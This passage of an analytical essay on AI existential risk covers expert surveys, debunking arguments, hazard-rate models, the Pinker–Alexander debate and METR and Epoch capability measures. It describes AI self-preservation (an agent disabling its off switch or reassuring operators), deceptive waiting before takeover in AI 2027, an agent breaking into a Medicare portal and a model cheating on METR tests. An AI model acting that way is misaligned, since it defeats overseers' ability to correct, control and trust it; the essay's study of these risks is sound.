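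Knowledge may not be the only reason for this gap. People who dislike AI seldom make a career of it, and experts' incomes depend on its success. Experts also have good reason to expect to share in the benefits, whereas a truck driver doesn't. Still, more than half of both the experts and the public worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI.

Pew asked about the overall effect of AI, so its results don't show what experts think about the risk of catastrophe or whether they have studied the arguments for it. Severin Field asked about both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from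 "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

Their answers fell into two clusters. In one, people saw AI as a tool that its users control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". In the other, people saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener had disagreed in much the same way in 1960.

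Some 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. That is a sensible position, because someone can think that Hubinger's estimate is far too high and still want researchers to work on the problem.

Field also tested how well the AI experts knew the arguments behind the warnings, and found that many knew little about one of the main ones, instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of systems with quite different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had at most heard the name. In the abstract, Field mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

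Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of AI came from ignorance. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about the danger comes from not knowing the research.

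The evidence for that suggestion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship that funded the survey. Only one in ten people answered, and those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

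Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay of 2000, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, and with fewer than thirty people per text, only a large effect would have shown up. Still, if scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments, reading them should have made some visible difference.

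One finding does favour the phobia claim. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and the industry engineers and researchers were the most likely to call the risks overstated. But each group knew more about its own subject. An engineer probably knows more about the mistakes today's systems make, while a safety researcher has spent more time on what might happen as systems make fewer of them.

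### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Even if everyone who feared AI were a technophobe, AI might still be dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but other chemists tested this one and it held up.

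The origin of a belief does sometimes matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns they took the pill, and has no other grounds for the belief, should give it up. A debunking argument tries to show that a real belief is like this one, and so deserves less trust because of what caused it. The argument applies to fear of AI as follows.

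1. People believe that AI may destroy humanity because of some cause, such as frightening films or a dislike of new things.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. Therefore the fact that they believe it is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The argument is sound for someone whose only source is *The Terminator*, since the studio would have made the same film if AI were harmless, and there may be a fair number of such people. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, points to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers called robots wipe out humanity. Such stories had been around for a century when audiences heard Coxon's warning.

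Discrediting the source of a belief leaves a person with no opinion, but critics of AI fear want to conclude that the danger is small. In Joyce's example, a person who learns that a pill made them believe Napoleon won at Waterloo can't conclude from this that he lost. They would need historical evidence to learn that he did. Likewise, showing that public fear comes from films removes a reason for thinking that AI is dangerous, but doesn't supply a reason for thinking that it is safe.

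The argument also has to be made separately for each believer, because people get their fear from different sources. Wiener's came from a program that learned to beat its author at checkers. Even if millions of people got their fear from films, critics would still have to answer his reasoning on its merits.

Predictions complicate the second step, because nothing in the future can cause a belief today. A weather forecaster's belief about tomorrow's rain is still trustworthy, because it responds to air pressure, which also affects whether it will rain. It is therefore useful to ask what would change a person's view on AI. Someone who would worry less if researchers found a reliable way to control advanced systems is responding to something that affects the danger. If someone would be just as frightened, or just as relaxed, whatever the researchers found, their belief is more like the one caused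 by the pill.

### Who gains from warnings and reassurances?

People also use debunking arguments against the AI industry. Some critics say companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Another charge is that they hope to steer lawmakers towards regulating imaginary future systems instead of the ones they are selling. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports, for example, that in 2023 OpenAI publicly asked for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, noticed that the company asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would have exempted everything it already had on the market.

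Philip Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting the idea that only its own brilliant men can understand what they are making, and that it now seems to believe this itself. As a result, journalists listen to both enthusiasts and doomsayers inside the companies and treat outside critics as an afterthought. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Jack Stilgoe of University College London adds that building rules around a "future fantasy" would mean neglecting the harder work of governing the technology people already have.

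These are good reasons to interview more people and to regulate present harms, but they are little evidence of whether the warnings are true. If the companies sincerely believe in the danger, as Ball allows, the warnings are not a sales trick, and the complaint is only that reporters trust insiders too readily. That complaint is fair, because training language models doesn't make someone an authority on how civilizations end, though linguists aren't authorities on that either.

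The simpler charge, that fear sells, is a reason to ignore some statements. A company that would warn of extinction with or without grounds is like the film studio, and its word alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the danger. But the charge can't explain where the idea came from, since Turing and Wiener had no AI products to sell. It also fits poorly with some of what the companies have done. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of several of them were calling for AI development to slow down. Such calls don't usually help sell a product, although a slowdown that applied to everyone might benefit whichever company was ahead.

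In another reply, Mowshowitz argues that workers keep resigning to speak, and that companies that wanted to spread fear would not discourage their staff from talking about it. He notes that when Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published interviews about existential risk with people from the AI companies, most of the speakers had already left those companies. He also quotes Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

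People who give up a well-paid job to deliver a warning are probably sincere, and so probably not doing the company's marketing, but sincere people are often wrong. Mowshowitz also overstates the need for staff to resign before they can speak, since Evan Hubinger gave his estimate while leading a team at Anthropic.

Resignations would be better evidence if anyone knew how many to expect. Suppose one researcher in 500 would quit in alarm even if the danger were slight, because any large group includes a few unusually anxious people, and one in 100 would quit if the evidence inside the companies were alarming. Among 2,000 researchers, that means 4 resignations in the first case and 20 in the second. A handful of famous departures therefore proves little until somebody counts the people who stayed and asks them why. Some may agree with Coxon but stay because they think they can do more good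 from inside, or because they need the salary.

Yampolskiy argued that people who offer reassurance have motives too. They usually have more money on their side. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 when he put the risk below 1 percent. ITIF, which gave Musk and Hawking its Luddite Award, has technology companies among its donors. Hilliard and one of her co-authors work for Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risks, and their paper recommends that companies monitor and audit their systems. On the other side, safety researchers depend on grants that would end if the danger went away, and Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 percent, has written books about it.

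Sometimes one person has both motives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. He also told *The Atlantic* that citizens of democracies were better off cheering for OpenAI than for authoritarian governments. Together, these positions imply that AI may be deadly and that his company should therefore build it first. The race argument is the part that earns OpenAI money. It needs more scrutiny than the warning, because someone can fully accept the warning and conclude that nobody should build such a system.

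## Why would the danger from AI grow over time?

Finding out who fears AI, or who profits from the fear, can't settle whether AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. People who claim that it does need to say exactly what they mean, because in one sense almost every danger grows over time.

### Two ways a danger can grow

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If it stays at the same value *h*, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

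1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

With a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, the total risk is about 0.1 percent over ten years and 1 percent over a century. The total grows only because people are exposed for longer, as they are to asteroids. AI could pose a risk of this kind even if nobody improved it. But the total would take more than a thousand years to reach 10 percent, so this growth can't justify anything like Hubinger's estimate for 2036.

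The disputed claim is that the hazard rate itself goes up. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*₁₀),

where *h*₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, *h*₂ in the second, and so on. The three cases below all start from the same invented hazard rate of 0.01 percent.

| Hazard rate | In year 5 | In year 10 | Total over 5 years | Total over 10 years |
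|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.75% |
| Doubles every year | 0.16% | 5.1% | 0.31% | About 10% |

When the hazard doubles every year, about half of the ten-year risk falls in the last year. Someone who looked back after five years would almost certainly have seen no catastrophe in any of the three cases. If they had started out thinking that a constant hazard and yearly doubling were equally likely, they should still give yearly doubling a probability of 49.9 percent after five calm years and 49 percent after nine. If the hazard does double yearly, the risk in the tenth year is 5 percent. This calculation supports the reply that a calm record proves little.

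Those calm years don't support yearly doubling either, since anyone can draw a curve that stays flat until next year and then rises. The example shows only how much the later hazard depends on the growth rate. The hazard also can't keep doubling, because it would pass 100 percent in year 15. So people who believe the hazard is rising need to explain what raises it, and for how long.

### What would push the hazard up?

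Their explanation usually has four premises.

- Developers keep making AI systems more capable.
- More capable systems can do more harm, either because someone misuses them or because they pursue goals that nobody intended.
- People give the systems more access and more autonomy.
- Safeguards don't improve as fast as the danger does.

The measured capability of AI systems has risen steeply for several years, but whether it will keep rising is a separate question from whether a rise would be dangerous. The simplest argument that it would be dangerous is about misuse. A more capable system is more useful to a biologist who wants to make a vaccine, but also to one who wants to make a weapon, even if the system has no bad intentions of its own.

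The harm from an AI system with unintended goals depends on what it can do and what people have connected it to. The journalist Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, gives the trivial example of a chatbot that keeps a conversation going a few turns too long. Its builders wanted it to be helpful and got something slightly different. The same kind of mistake would matter far more in a system that could use money, computer networks or weapons and that acted faster than people could supervise it.

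People have ordinary reasons to give AI that kind of access. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes programmers who now supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little help, instead of writing programs themselves. The agents can create other agents to do parts of the work, so the group resembles a very fast human organization. A supervisor who checked every step would lose most of the benefit. Each month without an accident also makes checking seem less necessary, so access can grow even when nobody is especially careless.

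In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. He should know how safety work is going inside his own company. But he was describing a problem of the previous few months, and a gap between capability and safeguards in 2026 doesn't show that it will keep widening.

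Pinker has long objected to arguments built like this one. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI start with a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, adding "one dubious assumption after another". That is a good objection to a detailed story in which every step has to happen, but it is weaker against these four premises, because most of them are matters of degree. For example, if people stopped giving AI more access but capability kept rising, the hazard would probably still rise, though more slowly. However, if the premise about safeguards is false, the hazard may not rise at all, even if the other three premises are true.

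### When safeguards keep up

Suppose that *d* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe if nobody took any precautions, and *f* is the share of those catastrophes that safeguards fail to prevent. The hazard rate is then

*h* = *d* × *f*.

In the table below, *d* doubles every year and the hazard again starts at 0.01 percent.

| Change in *f* each year | Hazard rate | Total over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
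| None | Doubles every year | About 10% |
| Falls by 29% | Doubles every two years | 0.75% |
| Falls by half | Stays constant | 0.1% |
| Falls by 60% | Falls by a fifth each year | 0.04% |

So capability can grow explosively while people become safer. But halving *f* every year is harder than it sounds. Safeguards that miss one potential catastrophe in ten in the first year must miss no more than about one in 5,000 by the tenth.

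AI may help improve the safeguards. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that if someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, others could use the same AI to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even a universal one. The article suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in arguments about AI, and says this makes them much more plausible.

This is a gap in many versions of the growth argument, which count only what capability adds to the danger. But how far the two effects cancel depends on the field. A software company can sometimes send a fix to all its customers within a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics before it protects billions of people, and an attacker needs only one virus that works. When the danger comes from the AI system itself, people also need some way to know that the AI they use as a guard is reliable.

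Slowing down, as Amodei asked, changes *d* instead. If *d* doubled every two years rather than every year, the ten-year risk would fall from 10 percent to 0.75 percent, even without better safeguards. But if safeguards never improved, the hazard would still reach 5 percent a year, in year 19 instead of year 10.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about most of these premises in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and stood by his opinion that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous". Alexander replied with an open letter, and Pinker returned to the subject in a much longer essay on 23 November.

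In his argument from the nature of intelligence, Pinker disputes that capability can simply keep rising. He thinks that people who predict superintelligence wrongly imagine intelligence as a single scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to machines. He had already debated this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in July 2022. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) is sympathetic to Pinker and traces his view to his research on regular and irregular verbs. Someone who has spent years working out how people produce the past tense is likely to ask what mechanisms would produce other abilities.

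Psychologists do have evidence for general intelligence in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern known as the *g* factor. In an email exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that people may have been misled about AI because they had seen so many bad objections to *g* that they came to think of intelligence as a single scale that could include any species or machine.

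Alexander thinks the scale is real. He cites studies that found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' test scores. The systems that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either. He also mentions a 2017 spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. The argument is deliberately absurd, since some machines, such as cruise ships, are larger than people.

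The test scores may rise together mainly because developers make each generation of systems larger and train it on more data. That hardly matters for predicting the next generation, as long as developers keep doing so. The cruise ship example is a good answer to the claim that comparisons of intelligence are meaningless. But we can know that the ship is bigger than a person without knowing whether it can get through a door. Similarly, we can know that a machine is smarter than a human without knowing what it can do to people who are trying to stop it.

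Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* develops this objection. In a 2015 radio interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's possible future to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. The comparison suggests helplessness without identifying the abilities that would make people helpless. Writers on AI also disagree about what they are measuring. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom's working definition is roughly how good it is at finding means to an end. A high score on familiar tasks might be poor evidence of either ability.

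That criticism is sound, but accepting it does not weaken the growth claim much. People who believe the claim can leave out the word "intelligence" and ask whether a system can find unknown flaws in software, conceal what it is doing, or guide someone through making a pathogen. Each of these abilities affects the hazard rate, whether or not they all reflect a single quantity, and researchers can test for each separately.

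Alexander concedes that today's AI is "spiky", meaning better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects that if it keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at what it does worst. This follows only if its weak abilities improve too. For example, an ability that starts at a tenth of the human level and doubles every year will pass the human level in the fourth year.

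Pinker's remaining point is that machines, too, have to learn about the world by experiment. Alexander says that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations for fluid flow. But mathematicians can check a proof without doing experiments, so this is little evidence of how fast an AI could develop a new weapon, which somebody would have to build and test. On the other hand, a system doesn't need to know everything to be dangerous, and a great deal of dangerous knowledge is already in libraries.

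### Pinker's earlier predictions

Alexander says Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that systems like it would get much more intelligent. By 2022 Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

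It is a poor record, although Alexander chose the examples and had a stake in the result. Pinker has since acknowledged part of it. He admits that he underestimated how capable large language models would become, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a report by The Decoder on his September letter.

We should therefore give less weight to Pinker's view of what the next model will be unable to do. But his errors don't show that capability will rise without limit. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and argues only that nobody has a good reason to think it will stop where it is today or just below human ability. That is a fair answer to someone who is sure it will stop there, but it gives no reason to think the limit is far above human ability.

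The danger from AI could level off even as test scores keep rising, if each improvement adds less to what a machine can achieve in the world. Hanania had written about such diminishing returns to intelligence before his exchange with Pinker. In chess, for example, a program that looks ten moves further ahead than its opponent still can't win from a hopeless position. But people don't know when a machine trying to break into a computer system would face a hopeless task, because they haven't found all the system's flaws.

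### Would a clever machine want power?

Pinker also thinks that stories of AI doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, IT之家 reports. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that being good at reaching goals is different from having any particular goal. Humans are intelligent and also want power because they evolved in competition with one another, he wrote, whereas engineers design AI systems and have no reason to give them that desire.

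This is a strong objection to any argument that clever machines will be ambitious because clever people often are. Many of the people Pinker criticizes agree with him. Bostrom also holds that intelligence and goals are independent, and concludes that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that leaves no room for human welfare. Neither of them thinks intelligence makes a machine cruel, but they disagree about whether a machine has to be cruel to be dangerous.

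The usual reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out a version of the idea in 2008, and Bostrom named it in 2012. Clark lists four intermediate aims that systems with very different goals would share:

- staying switched on
- protecting its main goals from being changed
- acquiring more resources
- improving its own abilities

A machine needs no wish for domination to pursue them, only a goal and enough competence to see what would help.

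For example, suppose an AI agent's only measure of success is whether it finishes a report on fish stocks. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing, because an operator might stop it. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 99 percent. An agent that always takes the action most likely to succeed will disable the switch, whatever the report is about.

A similar calculation shows why a goal's topic makes so little difference. Suppose a machine can end up in any of four situations. One is being switched off, and a machine that stays on can choose freely among the other three. If somebody picks its goal by ranking the four at random, there is a 75% chance that one of those three ranks first, which makes staying on the better choice. With 99 situations open to a running machine, the chance is 99%. The AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues proved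 more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

The weakness of such proofs is that developers don't pick goals at random. They can also change the goal in the first example by adding a penalty for disabling the switch. If finishing the report is worth 1 and the penalty is more than 0.09, the agent will do better by leaving the switch alone. But it might still raise its chance of finishing by sending the operator a reassuring message. Developers would have to penalize that too, along with every other tactic they could think of, and a more capable agent is likely to find more tactics.

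Clark takes another objection from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. When other participants in an online course on AI safety argued that reasoning from consequences is inevitable and that everyone must always optimize everything, he answered that people can act on principles instead. A machine that followed the rule "never interfere with the people supervising you", whatever the consequences, wouldn't disable its switch even to save the report. Instrumental convergence therefore applies only to systems that choose actions by their results, and it applies less to a system the more firmly other rules govern its behaviour. Developers have to find out by testing whether they can train a system to keep following such rules under pressure.

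Another critic doubts that we can ignore whether a machine really wants anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), consider whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and answer "That's between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies that whether an AI wants anything affects our predictions, and that much of the book's argument only makes sense if an AI does want things.

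Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about chess. Anyone who assumes that Stockfish is trying to win will predict its moves well, whatever is going on inside it. But the assumption fails outside the game. Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, even when that would hurt its chances of winning, because it calculates only chess positions. Instrumental convergence therefore requires a machine that can represent its own off switch and operators as part of the problem it is solving. An AI agent that works on a company's computers is much closer to meeting this condition than a chess program is.

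If a machine does meet the condition, its behaviour may also depend on how capable it is, because resisting people is useful only if it works. A weak system that tries to avoid being switched off will probably be switched off sooner, so cooperation is its best policy even if its goals are bad. Cooperation might not be the best policy for a much more capable system with the same goals. The hazard rate could therefore rise with capability even if nothing else about the system changes.

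The argument that the danger grows over time is also hard to test, because good behaviour in a weak system could mean either that its goals are harmless or that it is not yet strong enough to gain by resisting. Someone who treats bad behaviour as a warning and good behaviour as a disguise will conclude that the system is dangerous whatever it does. To avoid this, researchers need tests in which the two hypotheses predict different behaviour, such as giving a system what looks like a safe chance to escape supervision.

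### The paperclip machine

Pinker's favourite example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximizer. O'Connell (2026) describes Bostrom's version in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*. A stationery company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI turns all available matter, including every living thing, into paperclips or the equipment for making them. O'Connell, who spent months listening to people who worried about AI, didn't believe the scenario, but he notes that Bostrom meant it to be absurd, to show that even a trivial instruction could lead to disaster if nobody had given the machine the right goals.

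Pinker objects that the story assumes a system that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. In *Enlightenment Now* he added that the story makes the machine both brilliant and stupid, since a machine that could turn people into paperclips could presumably work out that nobody wanted it to. He argued that balancing several aims and understanding what someone meant are part of intelligence, so they should improve along with the rest of it.

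He is probably right that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant by the instruction, but it might not act on that understanding. A tax lawyer may know exactly what the legislators intended and still look for the loophole, because the client is paying for a lower tax bill. How the machine acts depends on what its training has rewarded.

Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports an AI practitioner's account of where the idea of the paperclip machine came from. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The paperclip machine is such a program with a badly specified reward, which counts paperclips but doesn't rule out unacceptable ways of making them. But the method worked reliably only in small, closed worlds such as chess, Go and simple video games, because the real world has far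 too many possible situations for a program to learn by trial and error. On this account, people who fear the paperclip machine are still thinking of AI as it was before 2017, when researchers at Google described the design behind today's language models.

Language models start out differently from the paperclip machine, because training on human writing teaches them a good deal about what people mean and what they object to. A current chatbot would very likely understand why it should not turn its users into paperclips. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks such as programming, and the rewards used in that training can again be slightly wrong. The pure paperclip machine is therefore a poor picture of present systems, though the mistake it illustrates is still possible.

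The growth argument also applies to an AI with many goals. Companies have many goals and still pollute rivers when clean water isn't among them. Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (23 November 2026) begins with such a scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe, then cures most diseases and ends poverty. Later it decides that humans are in the way of its building projects and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. An AI that first cures diseases is not obsessed with a single aim, so Pinker's objection to the paperclip machine doesn't apply to it.

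Other objections do, including that any detailed story of doom should be discounted. Pinker also jokes that 2027, which AI 2027 gave as the most likely year when it was published, was only about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so a quiet 2027 won't refute the ending.

### Is ordinary safety engineering enough?

According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He argues that talk of doom does nothing to prevent them, and that careful safety engineering would, if it rests on independent oversight, accountability and human control. He therefore seems to accept that AI can do serious harm through misuse or loss of control. He rejects the inference from such harm to extinction, and the idea that engineers will be unable to keep up.

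Persuasion supports this with a long list of earlier technologies, including railways, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. The article argues that society managed them best by combining clear government standards with procedures that didn't cost companies too much. Writers who see AI as a normal technology take a similar view.

Aviation is probably the best example on the list, because flying became far safer while aircraft became faster and larger. In terms of the earlier formula, *f* fell faster than *d* rose. But investigators achieved much of this by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash left other people alive to learn from it. The same method works for AI accidents of ordinary size, and a good safety system might catch the causes of a catastrophe while they are still producing small accidents. The method fails if a system behaves well until it is powerful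 enough to do otherwise, because there may then be no small accidents that reveal the problem.

Developers also have to do the safety engineering. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker mocked the idea that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it first. By autumn 2026, IT之家 reports, he had conceded that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had always warned about the risks.

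This concession matters more to the growth argument than his admission about language models. His earlier optimism depended on engineers behaving as engineers normally do. If they are releasing systems before testing them properly, that is evidence for the premise that safeguards lag behind. People can also correct this, so it is a weaker reason for despair than a proof that control is impossible would be.

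After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) went further in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*. He argued that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' preoccupation with a coming "machine god" was making it worse. He may be right that people who are thinking about superintelligence neglect dull work such as limiting what an agent can reach. But an agent that gets into a system it was not supposed to enter is also a small-scale example of what those people fear. Better security would help against both the mundane danger and the exotic one, so Korman's argument supports redirecting effort toward security, but it doesn't show that the danger will stay small.

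Alexander and Pinker are closer in practice than their tone suggests. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins (2026) finds that both think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. They disagree much more about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Pinker notes in his November essay that Alexander has put the chance at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026).

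Robbins leaves out a practical difference. Alexander wants better safety research, but also an international agreement to slow AI down, according to IT之家. The safety engineering Pinker recommends reduces *f*, the share of catastrophes that safeguards fail to prevent. A slowdown would reduce the rate at which *d* grows, which would give engineers more time. Someone who expects the hazard to double every ten years has little reason to accept a slowdown, but there is a very good reason to accept one if you expect it to double every year.

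## How fast is AI capability growing, and how far can the trend be extended?

If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, how fast its capability grows determines how long a good safety record can last. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have invented ways to measure it. Arguments made in 2026 mostly rely on two of them, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

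### Tasks measured in human hours

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to do most of its tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. There are over a hundred tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

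P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter than *H*, and it is a quarter of *H* when *b* is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. An agent with that horizon can still have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

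METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a current estimate of faster growth, with horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023 (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158 days). That is about sevenfold growth a year, with a range of fivefold to elevenfold.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for error in its estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing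 its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check that.

By spring 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

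When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers scored runs in which it cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### One score from many tests

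Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because once every new model scores 95 percent it can't tell them apart. Epoch therefore estimates a capability *C* for each model, together with a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that

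expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

fits all the results as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model with 165 points isn't 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra also leads in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 is ahead in software engineering. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while by OpenAI's internal version it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

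The technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure. The rule comes from models METR had already measured, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but people can use the rule to guess at horizons that METR can no longer measure. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used this kind of extrapolation to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

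Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Because this was a change of method, the acceleration might stop once developers have got most of the benefit.

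### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI could also accelerate progress by doing AI research, and this cause would not run out in the same way. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of whether this was already happening at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

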